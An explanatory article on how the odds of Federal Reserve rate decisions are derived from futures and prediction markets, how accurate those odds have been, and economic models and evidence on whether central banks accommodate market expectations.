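# Central banks and policymakers acting on market-implied expectations

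## How are the odds of a rate decision calculated, and how accurate are they?

A central bank influences an economy mainly through its policy rate, the short-term interest rate that it sets. Most other borrowing costs move with that rate, so traders bet on each decision in advance, and the press turns the prices of their bets into odds. Central bankers also read these odds and often prefer not to surprise traders, so the published odds may help cause the decision they forecast.

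In the United States the policy rate is the target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate on overnight unsecured loans between banks. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), part of the Federal Reserve, sets the range and usually moves it by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) at a time. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* lists eight scheduled two-day meetings a year. The committee publishes its decision at 2 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027* (2025), and the decision takes effect the next day. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the committee left the range at 3.75% to 4% on 28 October 2026, while two members voted for a quarter-point rise. Traders that morning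 put the odds of a rise at 86% for the December decision, which is due on the 9th.

Newspapers usually take the odds of a rate decision from federal funds futures, contracts whose final value depends on the average federal funds rate over a calendar month. Overnight index swaps provide similar information. One party pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual overnight rate over the period, so the fixed rate they agree on is roughly the average they expect. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a named event happens. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also surveys dealers and investors before each meeting, and news services poll economists. Survey respondents have no money at stake, so their answers contain no compensation for risk, but the answers quickly become outdated. Before the September 2026 meeting, MNI's *FOMC Meetings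 with S.E.P* (2026) described a consensus of analysts that had shifted to a quarter-point rise only after the previous week's inflation data, whereas a futures price would have moved within minutes of the release.

Federal Reserve staff report market pricing to the committee that sets rates. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the market had priced in about a one-in-three chance of a rate rise before the July 2026 meeting.

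### From a futures price to a probability

A federal funds futures contract settles at 100 minus the average effective rate for its month. The effective rate is the median, weighted by volume, of the rates actually paid on each day's loans, and it normally lies somewhere inside the target range. Suppose that it stands at 3.88% at the start of December 2026, and that traders consider only two outcomes: no change, or a rise of 25 basis points with probability p. A rise announced on 9 December applies from the 10th, so it covers 22 of the month's 31 days. The expected average for December is then

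3.88 + (22/31) × 0.25 × p

If the December contract trades at 95.96, it implies an average rate of 100 − 95.96 = 4.04%, which is 0.16 percentage points above the starting rate. If a rise were certain, the difference would be 0.177 points, so the probability p is 0.16 / 0.177, or about 0.9. This is a market-implied probability, meaning the chance of a decision calculated from a traded price on the assumption that traders demand no premium for bearing risk. When it is close to 100%, traders call the decision "priced in". The surprise is the difference between what the committee then does and what was priced in just beforehand.

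The calculation is simple but sensitive to small errors. A one-basis-point change in the price of this contract shifts the implied probability by almost six percentage points, and an error of one basis point in the assumed starting rate has the same effect. The sensitivity is much greater for meetings late in a month. A change announced on 28 October covers only three days of October, so even a certain quarter-point rise would lift the month's average rate by just 2.4 basis points, and one basis point of noise in the price would shift the odds by about 40 percentage points.

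Most published odds come from FedWatch, a tool from CME Group, the company that runs the futures exchange. FedWatch starts from a month with no meeting. The rate should be flat throughout such a month, so its contract gives the rate at the end of the month before and at the start of the month after. In CME Group's worked example, the meeting of 21 September 2022, the October contract stood at 96.94, which put the rate after the meeting at 3.06%. The September contract implied an average of 2.5525% over 21 days at the old rate and nine at the new one, so the old rate was 2.335%. The expected change was therefore 0.725 percentage points, or 2.9 rises of 25 basis points each. FedWatch converts the 0.9 into a 90% chance of three such rises (0.75 points in total), which leaves a 10% chance of two (0.5 points).

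The tool calculates the odds for later meetings by multiplying the probabilities from each meeting. CME Group's example has an 81% chance of a half-point rise in November 2022 and a 19% chance of a larger one. Combining these with the September figures gives about a 75% chance that the two meetings together would add 125 basis points. This method treats the two decisions as independent, which they rarely are. A committee that holds back at one meeting may well do more at the next, or it may hold back again because the economy is weakening.

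The odds have a more basic limitation, even for the next meeting. A futures price gives only the expected rate, and many sets of odds share the same expected rate. FedWatch gets a unique answer by allowing only two neighbouring outcomes. For the December 2026 meeting, EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026) reported on the morning of 4 December a 92.6% chance of a quarter-point rise, 7.4% for something larger and exactly 0% for no change. The zero comes from the method, and traders need not have ruled out no change. Less than an hour later, EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026) reported 94.6% for a quarter point and 5.4% for a half point. These later figures imply an expected rise of 26.35 basis points, but so would a 5% chance of no change, 84.6% of a quarter point and 10.4% of a half point. A certain quarter-point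 rise would also fit the same price if the effective rate drifted up by a little over one basis point inside its range.

The headline number can also mislead about the direction in which rate expectations are moving. Between those two readings, the odds of a quarter-point rise went up even though the expected rise fell from 26.85 basis points to 26.35. The increase came entirely from lower odds of a half-point rise.

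Prediction markets avoid the two-outcome assumption because they sell each outcome separately. Kalshi, which opened in 2021 under the supervision of the US derivatives regulator, lists several contracts for each meeting, each paying a dollar if the top of the target range ends above a given level. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives the odds of each outcome. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example using July 2025 prices for the December 2025 contracts. "Above 4.00%" had last traded at 40 cents and "above 4.25%" at 22 cents, which implied an 18% chance of a range of 4.00% to 4.25%. For the October 2025 meeting, Kalshi prices gave some probability to seven outcomes, while the futures method allows two.

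In late 2026, Polymarket and FedWatch both showed odds of about 95% for the Fed's December decision, but for different outcomes. EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026) reported FedWatch's odds of a quarter-point rise on 18 November. The only other outcome it listed was a half-point rise, so FedWatch's odds already excluded the possibility of no rise. EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026) reported that on 29 November Polymarket's prices implied a 95% chance of a rise of any size, up from the mid-70s earlier in the month, which left about a 5% chance of no rise.

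### Why a price is not quite a probability

All of these calculations treat the price of a bet as the chance of winning it. The two differ because traders care about the circumstances in which they get paid. A bank with a large bond portfolio, for example, loses money when rates rise, because the bonds it already holds fall in value. A contract that pays out when rates rise insures the bank against that loss, and people will pay more for insurance than it returns on average. The excess is a risk premium. Economists call the probability taken directly from the price a risk-neutral probability, to distinguish it from the actual chance of the event.

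A risk premium distorts the implied odds more when the decision is uncertain. Suppose that a dollar received after a rate rise is worth 1.2 times as much to the typical trader as a dollar received after no change. If the true chance of a rise is q, the market-implied probability is 1.2q / (1.2q + 1 − q). A true chance of 50% becomes 54.5%, 85% becomes 87.2%, and 98% becomes 98.3%. Because the distortion nearly disappears when the outcome is almost certain, it matters more three months before a meeting than the day before. A risk premium can also make a rate cut look more likely than it is, because investors who fear a recession will overpay for contracts that gain when rates fall.

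Diercks and colleagues describe a case where hedging of this kind may have changed which outcome looked most likely from option prices. They compared Kalshi prices with options on SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by US government debt. For the last quarter of 2025, the options implied that no cut was most likely, while Kalshi, federal funds futures and the New York Fed's survey all pointed towards a quarter-point cut. Part of the gap arose because SOFR was about six basis points above the federal funds rate. They suggest that the rest could reflect large institutions paying for protection against rates staying high. This is plausible, but such a premium can't be observed directly, and the main reason to suspect one here is that the option prices differed from the survey.

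*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026), which studied Kalshi's inflation contracts, gives several reasons to treat Kalshi's prices as only approximate probabilities, including fees, thin trading, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the market power of large traders. Prices also have to stay between one cent and 99 cents, so a remote outcome can look more likely than anyone thinks it is. Still, Kalshi attracts more small investors than the futures market does, and they have less reason to hedge. That may make its premium smaller, but this has to be checked against its track record.

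### How good the forecasts have been

Diercks and colleagues tested that record in a Federal Reserve staff paper, which does not represent the Fed's official views. They covered all FOMC meetings since 2022, which is about 32 decisions by the end of 2025 at eight a year. They compared three forecasts from Kalshi with federal funds futures and the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations. The Kalshi forecasts were the mean, median and mode (the single most likely outcome) of its distribution. For each day from 160 days before a meeting up to the meeting itself, they measured how far each forecast was from the rate that followed. Their main measure was the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of its direction.

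At long range the sources performed much alike. About 150 days out, Kalshi's average error was very close to that of the professionals in the survey. With around 60 days to go Kalshi had a slight edge over futures. The striking result comes at the end. The paper gives these errors for the day of the decision, in percentage points:

| | Futures | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
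| Mean absolute error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Root mean square error | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's median and mode were right every time, which the paper reports as a statistically significant improvement on futures. This result needs closer scrutiny because it has become the main one used to promote prediction markets as a guide to the Fed.

A futures price gives a mean, which can fall between two possible decisions, while a mode is always one of them. Suppose traders put 60% on a cut of 50 basis points and 40% on a cut of 25. The mode is 50 and the mean is 40. If the committee cuts by 50, the mode has no error and the mean is off by 10 basis points, even though both reflect the same beliefs. The fair comparison is between Kalshi's mean and the futures mean. These tie on absolute error, and Kalshi does a little worse on root mean square error, which penalizes large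 misses more heavily. Diercks and colleagues say that one meeting drives the gap between Kalshi's mode and futures. In September 2024 traders were split between cuts of 25 and 50 basis points, Kalshi's prices leaned toward 50, and the committee cut by 50. If it had cut by 25, Kalshi's mode would not have a perfect record. A significance test that depends on one meeting is not good evidence that Kalshi is the better forecaster.

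The market's clean record over 32 meetings shows that surprises on the day have been rare and small. Futures missed by an average of one basis point, a twenty-fifth of an ordinary move. The record does not prove that the market is never wrong, because a forecaster who missed one decision in eleven on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of calling all 32 correctly.

These errors don't measure how accurate the probabilities are. The mode counts as correct whether traders gave it 55% or 99%, but someone relying on the odds needs to know whether events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, which forecasters call calibration. Diercks and colleagues test it by finding where each actual outcome fell within the distribution implied by Kalshi's prices. If the distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes should land in the lowest tenth, half in the lower half, and so on. The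 results for rate decisions were consistent with that pattern, both 28 days ahead and on the day itself. The fit was weaker for unemployment and headline inflation, where low readings came up a little too often. This suggests that traders were overpaying for protection against high readings, which is some evidence of a risk premium. The test found no such evidence for rate contracts, but with about 32 meetings it could easily have missed a modest premium.

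The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual way to grade individual probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Before the July 2026 meeting, the market-implied chance of a rise was about one third. The committee left rates alone, although three members voted to raise them, so the forecast scored (0 − 1/3)², or 0.11. If the committee had raised rates, the score would have been (1 − 1/3)², or 0.44. An average over many meetings is more informative than either score alone, because a forecast of one third is compatible with either outcome.

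Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of a rise is q and the forecaster reports r. The expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which rearranges to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when r equals q. Honest reporting therefore gets the best score on average, and a scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would do best by reporting 100%. The logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is proper.

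The derivation holds q fixed while r varies, which assumes that publishing the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. That assumption is safe for rain, but it needs checking when the event is a decision by people who read the forecast.

It is also hard to tell forecasters apart by their scores on the eve of meetings. A forecaster who says 95% each time and is always right averages 0.0025, and one who says 99% averages 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and both forecasters could have copied their numbers from the futures market. Differences in skill are easier to see in forecasts made weeks or months ahead, when the odds are still moving.

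The odds move in response to officials' remarks and economic data. Before the July 2025 meeting, remarks by two Federal Reserve governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, helped push Kalshi's implied chance of a cut up to 25%. A strong employment report then lowered it, and the chance of no change jumped above 90%. In the paper's regressions, a consumer price reading 0.1 percentage points above the economists' consensus raises the expected policy rate by three to four basis points within the day. By the eve of a meeting, traders have therefore taken in most of what the committee knows about the economy and much of what its members have said about their intentions. That alone might produce a near-perfect record, but so might a committee that looked at the odds and chose not to surprise traders. The forecast error would be zero in either case, so measuring the forecasts more precisely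 will not show which explanation is right.

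## Why would a central bank avoid surprising markets?

The usual reason for avoiding surprises is that they move long-term interest rates, and with them the prices of bonds and shares. Many banks and funds hold these assets with borrowed money, so a sudden fall in prices can leave them unable to lend, and the harm then spreads to output and jobs. Even a committee that cares only about inflation and employment therefore has a reason to hesitate before raising rates by a half point when traders have priced in a quarter. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2018) quotes Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, telling the FOMC in August 2004 that ideally markets would "respond with a shrug" when it moved.

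In economists' models of this motive, a central bank that worries about markets responds too little to some kinds of news. In some of the models, but not all, the odds that markets assign to a particular decision affect that decision.

### A bank that tries not to alarm bond investors

Stein and Sunderam assume that the central bank dislikes volatility in the bond market and knows something investors don't about the policy rate it is ultimately aiming for, which they call its target. This private knowledge can be small, and might be just the bank's own inflation forecast or the weight it currently gives to unemployment. But there must be some, because otherwise investors would react to economic data and never to the decision itself.

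At each meeting the bank picks the policy rate that minimizes a loss:

(target − policy rate)² + θ × (change in the long-term rate)²

The number θ (theta) measures how much the bank dislikes bond volatility. Changes in the target are permanent on average, so the long-term rate equals investors' best estimate of the current target. The bank moves towards the target by partial adjustment:

new rate = old rate + k × (target − old rate) + noise

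If k is 1, the bank closes the whole gap at once. Investors see the new rate but not the target, so they have to guess k to infer the target.

The logic is easiest to follow without the noise. Suppose that the rate starts at its target and the target then rises by one percentage point. The bank raises its rate by k. Investors who believe that it closes a fraction m of any gap will conclude that the target has risen by k/m, and the long-term rate moves by that amount. The bank's loss is

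(1 − k)² + θ(k/m)²

On the day of the meeting the bank can't change what investors believe, so it treats m as fixed. The loss is then smallest when k = m²/(m² + θ). Investors understand the bank's incentives, however, so in equilibrium their guess is correct and m equals k. Leaving aside a degenerate solution in which the rate never moves, this gives

k² − k + θ = 0, so k = (1 ± √(1 − 4θ))/2

With θ = 0.16, k is either 0.8 or 0.2.

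If the bank's target rises by 100 basis points and investors expect the bank to close the whole gap, the bank does best to raise the rate by only 86 points, because investors will think the target has risen by 86. Once investors learn to expect this, they correctly infer a 100-point rise in the target from an 86-point rise in the rate. The bank's best choice then falls to 82 points, then 81, and settles at 80, or 0.8 of the gap. The solution at 0.2 is not stable, because if investors' guess falls slightly below 0.2, the bank's best response is to go lower still.

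At k = 0.8 the bank raises its rate by 80 basis points. Investors divide by 0.8, conclude that the target has risen by 100, and push the long-term rate up by 100, just as they would have if the bank had raised its rate by the full 100. The bank's caution does nothing to calm the market and leaves the policy rate 20 basis points below its target. The loss is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for full adjustment.

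The bank still can't get to 0.16, because if investors expected full adjustment, it would fall short of that to cut its loss to about 0.14. Economists call this a time-consistency problem because the best plan to announce in advance is not the best one to carry out later.

The result is less stark when there is some noise. In practice, rate changes come in round numbers, so investors cannot work out the target exactly, and a bank that moves more slowly does calm the bond market a little. The harm from moving slowly still outweighs the benefit of this calm. Stein and Sunderam therefore suggest appointing a central banker who cares less about the bond market than society does, or building a culture inside the bank that pays less attention to short-term market moves. Without noise, the best central banker would have a θ of zero. In one of their examples with noise, society's θ is 0.2, the best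 central banker's is 0.02, and the appointment reduces the loss by 9%.

The bank also acts as slowly on public news as on private news. Suppose inflation jumps and everyone sees it. Long-term rates are about to rise, and the bank can try to limit the rise by acting as though it had private information pointing the other way, so it raises its policy rate by less than the inflation figure warrants. For similar reasons, it responds directly to the bond market. If investors demand more compensation for holding long-term bonds, long-term rates rise even though nobody has changed their mind about the target. With θ = 0.16, the bank would cut its policy rate by 20 basis points for every 100-basis-point rise of this sort. Investors also recognize that these moves are meant to limit changes in long-term rates.

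Stein and Sunderam don't claim that this explains all of the Fed's slowness. In quarterly US data, the policy rate behaves like a weighted average with a weight of about 0.85 on its own previous value. One of their simulations, with a modest θ of 0.2, reproduces that weight. But actual rate changes have a correlation of about 0.3 with the changes two quarters earlier, and in that simulation the correlation is close to zero. Apart from any concern about bond investors, a bank may move slowly because it is unsure how strongly the economy will respond, as William Brainard argued in 1967.

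### When investors expect the bank to make a mistake

In December 2007 the Fed cut its rate by a quarter point. Traders had expected a larger cut, and share prices fell. Some on Wall Street said the Fed had not grasped how bad things were. Caballero and Simsek (2022) model this kind of disagreement in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets*. Investors in their model do not think the central bank knows more than they do. They have their own view of the economy, and when the bank acts on a different view, they regard its decision as a "mistake".

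These expected mistakes affect spending straight away. In the simplest version of the model, with fixed prices,

output gap = −(policy rate − normal rate) + demand + output gap that investors expect next period

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. The last term is there because people who expect a weak economy spend less today. The bank sets the rate before it knows the period's demand, choosing the rate at which it forecasts a gap of zero.

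Suppose the bank becomes convinced that demand is permanently 1% stronger, and investors don't believe it. Suppose also that 60% of any disagreement survives into the next period. Investors then expect the bank's rate to be too high next period as well, and they expect output to fall 0.6% short. That expectation takes 0.6% off spending now. The bank had thought that it would need to raise its rate by a full percentage point, but investors' pessimism has done part of the work, so 0.4 points is enough. Writing φ (phi) for the share of disagreement that survives, the bank's best choice is

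policy rate = normal rate + (1 − φ) × bank's view of demand + φ × investors' view of demand

Conversely, if investors become 1% more optimistic and the bank's own view does not change, the bank still has to raise its rate by 0.6 points, because otherwise their optimism would push output above its sustainable level.

This gives a different explanation for gradual policy, in which the bank moves slowly even though it doesn't dislike volatility. After that first rise of 0.4 points, the bank expects its rate to be 0.64 points above normal in the next period and 0.78 in the one after, because it thinks investors will come to share its view as data arrive. Investors agree with the bank about today's rate, but they expect 0.24 and then 0.14 because they think the data will lead the bank to adopt their view.

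Caballero and Simsek describe the bank as partially accommodating investors' view of *demand*. Investors' forecast of the rate decision plays no part. This is clearest in a version of the model where investors can't observe the bank's view before the meeting. The decision then surprises them, and long-term rates and share prices jump. Yet the bank sets exactly the same rate it would have set if they had known its view all along. The rate they expected isn't in the formula. As long as the bank can predict how investors will react, it can allow for the reaction and still expect to hit its goal.

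In this model, surprises do harm when the bank misjudges how markets will react. A rate rise may reflect a temporary concern or a lasting change of view, but investors see only the rise. If they mistake a temporary concern for a lasting one, long-term rates go up by more than the bank intended, and output is too low even by the bank's own forecast. Caballero and Simsek call this a tantrum shock, after the "taper tantrum" of 2013, when investors seem to have read one step towards tighter policy as the start of a tightening cycle. A bank that fears such a reaction moves more cautiously, accepting a small expected miss in output to reduce the risk of a large one.

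A central bank can lower that risk by explaining its thinking in advance. This is one reason for forward guidance, meaning public statements about its likely future decisions. But guidance has a drawback, according to *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions* (Caballero and Simsek, 2026). It moves asset prices on the day it is announced, whether or not the economy needs them to move then, and a central bank that changes its rate only gradually cannot fully offset the effect. Investors therefore feel some of the shock on the day of the announcement instead of the day of the decision.

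### When investors have already placed their bets

In Bonomi and Uppal (2024), in *Kites and Quails*, the rate that investors are prepared for does enter the decision directly. Their model covers the weeks between two meetings. The central bank learns something about the rate that the economy needs and makes a public statement. Investors then choose their portfolios, each of which does best at some particular policy rate. After that, more news arrives, and the bank makes its decision. Investors lose money in proportion to the square of the distance between the rate they prepared for and the rate they get. The bank counts part of this cost as its own, so it minimizes

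(1 − α) × (rate − what the economy needs)² + α × average of (rate − what each investor prepared for)²

The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. The solution is a simple average:

rate = (1 − α) × what the economy needs + α × what investors prepared for on average

Suppose α is 0.4. Early in the cycle, the bank announces that it sees a need to raise rates by 25 basis points, and investors prepare for it. A bad inflation report then increases the needed rise to 50, but the bank raises rates by only 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 basis points. News released before investors chose their portfolios affects the decision fully, while later news has only 60% of its full effect. From here on, "accommodation" means making a decision partly because markets expect it.

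Bonomi and Uppal acknowledge that underreaction follows almost immediately from their assumption that the bank is worse off when it surprises markets. So the model can't show that real central banks underreact. It is more useful for working out the consequences if they do.

This gives investors influence over policy. If N large institutions matter equally to the central bank, each can shift the rate by α/N for every unit it shifts its own position. With four institutions and α = 0.4, an institution that prepares for a rate 10 basis points lower will lower the actual rate by one basis point. Large banks tend to lose money when rates rise unexpectedly. In the model, they therefore take positions that would lose even more from a rise, because this makes the central bank more reluctant to raise rates. The rate ends up lower on average than economic conditions warrant. Bonomi and Uppal cite earlier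 research that found the four largest US banks typically held derivatives that added to their exposure to interest rates. That fits the theory, but banks could hold such positions for other reasons.

If investors shade their positions downwards, the central bank is also tempted to exaggerate the rate rises it has in mind, and investors learn to discount what it says.

Bonomi and Uppal's remedy resembles Stein and Sunderam's. In their model, society does best with a central banker who gives markets less weight than society itself does. The ideal weight is still above zero, because accommodating markets does reduce the damage from surprises. Bonomi and Uppal call a central banker who gives markets little weight a "kite", after the bird of prey, and one who gives them a lot a "quail".

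### Moving slowly and doing what is priced in

Moving slowly and avoiding surprises are separate habits that lead to different predictions, though people often confuse them. A central bank can move slowly and still surprise traders, for example by raising rates a quarter point when they had priced in a half. It can also move fast without surprising them, as the FOMC did in September 2022 when it raised rates by the three-quarters of a point that futures prices had implied.

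The three models differ in how the bank responds when the market-implied odds change but the economic news does not. In Stein and Sunderam's main model, how quickly the bank adjusts rates depends on what investors believe about its general habits, and the odds for a particular meeting have no separate influence. In Caballero and Simsek's model, new odds would matter only if they came with a new view of the economy. In Bonomi and Uppal's, a change in the odds changes the decision once investors have adjusted their portfolios to it.

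Because actual decisions come in steps of 25 basis points, accommodation can determine which step a committee chooses. Suppose α is again 0.4 and the committee is choosing between a rise of 25 points and a rise of 50. If it ignored markets, it would choose 50 whenever the economy needed more than 37.5. If investors have prepared for 25, the economy has to need about 46 before the committee will choose 50. If they have prepared for 50, a need of 29 is enough. So when the need lies between 29 and 46, the committee does whatever investors have prepared for, and either forecast would come true. Outside that range, the committee makes the same choice whichever rise investors have prepared for. If investors are evenly split, the threshold returns to 37.5 and their expectations have no effect, so market odds matter most when they strongly favour one rise and the economic case is close.

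Stein and Sunderam reach a similar conclusion in a hypothetical example outside their main model. A central bank is deciding whether to start tapering (slowing its bond purchases). Investors come to believe, for no good reason, that it will taper only if the next payroll report shows more than 200,000 new jobs. The report shows 160,000. The bank knows that the difference means very little, but a taper would now shock markets, so it may wait, in part because investors arbitrarily expected it to.

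A central bank that dislikes volatility has a reason to do what investors expect. Suppose that the bank's private information could move investors' estimate of its target by anything from −100 to +100 basis points, with every value equally likely, and that it plans to taper if the value is positive. The probability of a taper is then 50%. A taper would raise investors' estimate by 50 points on average and a decision to wait would lower it by 50, so a dislike of volatility favours neither choice. After the weak report, investors think that the bank will taper only if the value is above 50, and the probability drops to 25%. A taper would now raise their estimate by 75 points on average, while waiting would lower it by only 25. The bank's own view of the economy hasn't changed, but tapering has become much more disruptive than waiting. Stein and Sunderam note that investors' belief is only partly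 self-fulfilling, because the bank becomes more reluctant to taper, but not necessarily by as much as investors suppose.

Expected decisions are easy to make for the same reason. The run-up to the Fed's first $10 billion taper, in December 2013, was turbulent. The Fed then cut its purchases by another $10 billion at each of the following meetings, and investors soon saw this as the default, even though the Fed said in every statement that purchases were "not on a preset course". Investors learned very little from each further cut, so it caused little trouble.

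Officials may also avoid surprises to protect their reputations. In *Central Banking with Many Voices*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) assumes that policymakers dislike appearing to have changed their minds. The rate they choose is then a weighted average of what the committee prefers on the day and what officials had earlier led markets to think it preferred. This gives each member a reason to influence market expectations before other members do, through speeches or leaks to journalists. When members disagree strongly enough, they all do this. Their efforts cancel out, and the committee has less freedom to respond to later news. Vissing-Jorgensen thinks the problem would shrink if the public better understood the Fed's reaction function, which is how its decisions depend on economic data and other inputs. A change of course would then look like a response to news rather than inconsistency.

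The models differ on whether the source of an expectation matters. In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, the committee is worse off when it departs from what its own members have signalled, so a forecast that an outsider made up would put no pressure on it. In Bonomi and Uppal's model, a baseless forecast matters as much as a sound one if investors have bet on it. A forecast that nobody acts on has no effect in either model, however widely the press reports it.

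### The case for a surprise

Sometimes the decision markets expect is the wrong one. In late January 2022, US inflation was high, the policy rate was still close to zero, and futures implied only a 5% chance of a rise at that week's meeting. Axios' *Why the Fed might want to jolt the markets* set out the case for doing more than traders expected. Markets had begun to adjust in an orderly way. The inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds had risen 58 basis points since early November, and share prices had fallen nearly 8% from their peak without falling more than 2% in a day. But borrowing was still cheap. Companies at the lower end of investment grade were paying 1.1 percentage points more than the government to borrow, compared with an average of 1.59 in 2019.

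Mark Sobel of the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, argued that "a measured jolt" could bring markets into line with the Fed's outlook without too much volatility. The Fed could have signalled that it might raise rates at consecutive meetings, or by half a point at a time. More drastically, it could have stopped buying bonds immediately, or raised rates that week. Axios noted that the stronger measures might disrupt markets and set back the recovery.

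This argument exposes a weakness in Stein and Sunderam's loss function for the bank, which treats every move in long-term rates as harmful. When a central bank has fallen behind inflation, a rise in long-term rates is much of what it is trying to achieve, since households and companies pay those rates. Stein and Sunderam acknowledge that the time-consistency problem would disappear if the bank's goal were a particular long-term rate. They defend their version partly by arguing that the short-term rate has effects of its own, for example on how much banks lend.

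The FOMC did not raise rates that January. It started in March with a quarter point, and by June it was raising rates by three-quarters of a point at a time, which suggests that it had started too late. The faster pace is weaker evidence that a surprise increase in January would have worked better, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February pushed up energy and food prices, and nobody at the January meeting could have known that would happen.

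Even economists who want central banks to care less about markets are wary of sudden surprises. Stein and Sunderam warn against going "cold turkey", and their noise-free formula shows why. Investors will read an unexpected move of 25 basis points as a change of about 31 in the bank's target if they think it closes 80% of any gap between its rate and its target, but as a change of 125 if they think it closes only 20%. Because markets react more violently to a sudden move by a bank known for moving slowly, catching up by surprise is most dangerous for cautious banks, which are also the most likely to fall behind. Stein and Sunderam would have a bank change its reputation gradually, so that investors have time to adjust their expectations.

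## Is there evidence that market odds change rate decisions?

The outcome with the highest odds on Kalshi matched every Fed decision in the years that Diercks and colleagues studied. There are three possible explanations. The committee and traders may reach the same conclusion from the same economic data. The committee may signal its choice before the meeting, and traders may believe it. Or the committee may accommodate traders by choosing what they expect, to avoid a surprise. The odds help cause the decision only if the committee accommodates traders.

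Market odds can predict a rate decision accurately whether or not they influenced it. Suppose that inflation comes in high two weeks before a meeting, the odds of a rate rise go from 50% to 95%, and the committee raises rates. The committee may never have looked at the odds, which rose because traders understood how it reacts to inflation. It may have settled on a rise early and let a reporter know. Or it may have been divided and raised rates only because waiting would have shocked traders. In all three cases, the odds would look equally accurate and would move before the decision, so neither their accuracy nor their timing shows which case occurred.

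To separate the explanations, a researcher needs the odds to change for a reason unrelated to the economy or the bank's own signals. For example, a fund forced to close a losing bet might buy enough futures to push up the odds of a cut. If committees tend to follow such moves, they are accommodating the market. The moves should make no difference to their decisions if they respond only to the data or have already decided.

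The Fed meets far too rarely to test this with an experiment. Suppose an experimenter could raise the market odds of a rate rise by 10 percentage points before a random half of meetings, and that this increased the true chance of a rise from 50% to 54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 4,900 meetings, or roughly 600 years of Fed decisions. Even if economic data explained nine-tenths of the variation in decisions, the experiment would take about 60 years. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists of what officials have told each other, how the Fed has responded to share prices, and a few decisions where the market odds and the economic case seemed to diverge.

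### What officials have told each other

The Fed publishes verbatim transcripts of FOMC meetings after about five years. At the June 2012 meeting, Richard Fisher, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, asked colleagues to keep their options open and not to use "the argument that markets expect us to do X or Y". He also asked why markets expected it, since officials' speeches had not covered the same topics as their private discussion. In October 1989, Alan Greenspan complained that two newspaper articles had "very severely restricted our options, or it could".

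Both remarks come from *Central Banking with Many Voices*, for which Vissing-Jorgensen searched FOMC documents from 1948 to 2013 and found 114 that discussed leaks. Fisher would have had little reason to object to an argument nobody made, so his complaint is good evidence that some members treated market expectations as a reason to act, but it isn't evidence that the argument ever changed a vote.

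The search results also mostly concern expectations that officials had created themselves, because Vissing-Jorgensen looked for the word "leak" and the names of three newspapers. A member who argued for a rate cut because futures had priced it in would not have turned up unless the discussion also included those search terms. These documents therefore can't show whether the committee gives the same weight to expectations that traders form on their own.

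Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, made a more direct admission at a press conference in December 2021. He was explaining why the committee had kept to its planned pace for slowing bond purchases in November, even though wage data published just before that meeting had come in high. According to Mellon (2022), an investment firm's commentary, Powell had wondered "for a second" about going faster, but the committee went with the plan it had already "socialized". The central bank in Bonomi and Uppal's model behaves similarly, responding less to news that arrives after investors have placed their bets. But the Fed had announced that plan itself. It doubled the pace in December, so accommodating market expectations may have delayed the change by six weeks.

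Vissing-Jorgensen also offers some statistical evidence. From 1982 to 1993, the Fed made 62 of its 93 rate changes between scheduled meetings. It began announcing rate changes in February 1994, and from then until 2016 it made only 7 of its 62 changes between meetings. Vissing-Jorgensen concludes that once the Fed had disclosed its position, it became reluctant to change course before the next meeting. That is plausible, although an announced change between meetings also alarms markets in a way an unannounced one does not. The drop therefore shows that the Fed dislikes surprising people, but not that the committee chooses a different rate when the odds are different.

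In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, committee members compete to influence market expectations before a vote because those expectations affect the decision. Suppose a committee has two members, a "dove" who wants to raise rates by 25 basis points and a "hawk" who wants 75, so their average is 50. Suppose also that the committee gives a weight of 0.4 to what officials have led markets to believe about that average. If only the hawk talks to the press, the hawk's best strategy is to make markets think the average is 75. The committee then raises rates by 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60 basis points, which is 10 more than the members' true average.

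The dove has the same incentive, so both talk, and markets end up correctly believing that the average is 50. But if later news raises the policymakers' own average to 70, the committee raises rates by only 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. Both would have been better off if neither had talked. In this example, each still does better by talking, whatever the other does, as long as later news typically moves each policymaker's preferred rate by less than about 18 basis points. If they expect bigger news, flexibility matters more to them and both can stay silent.

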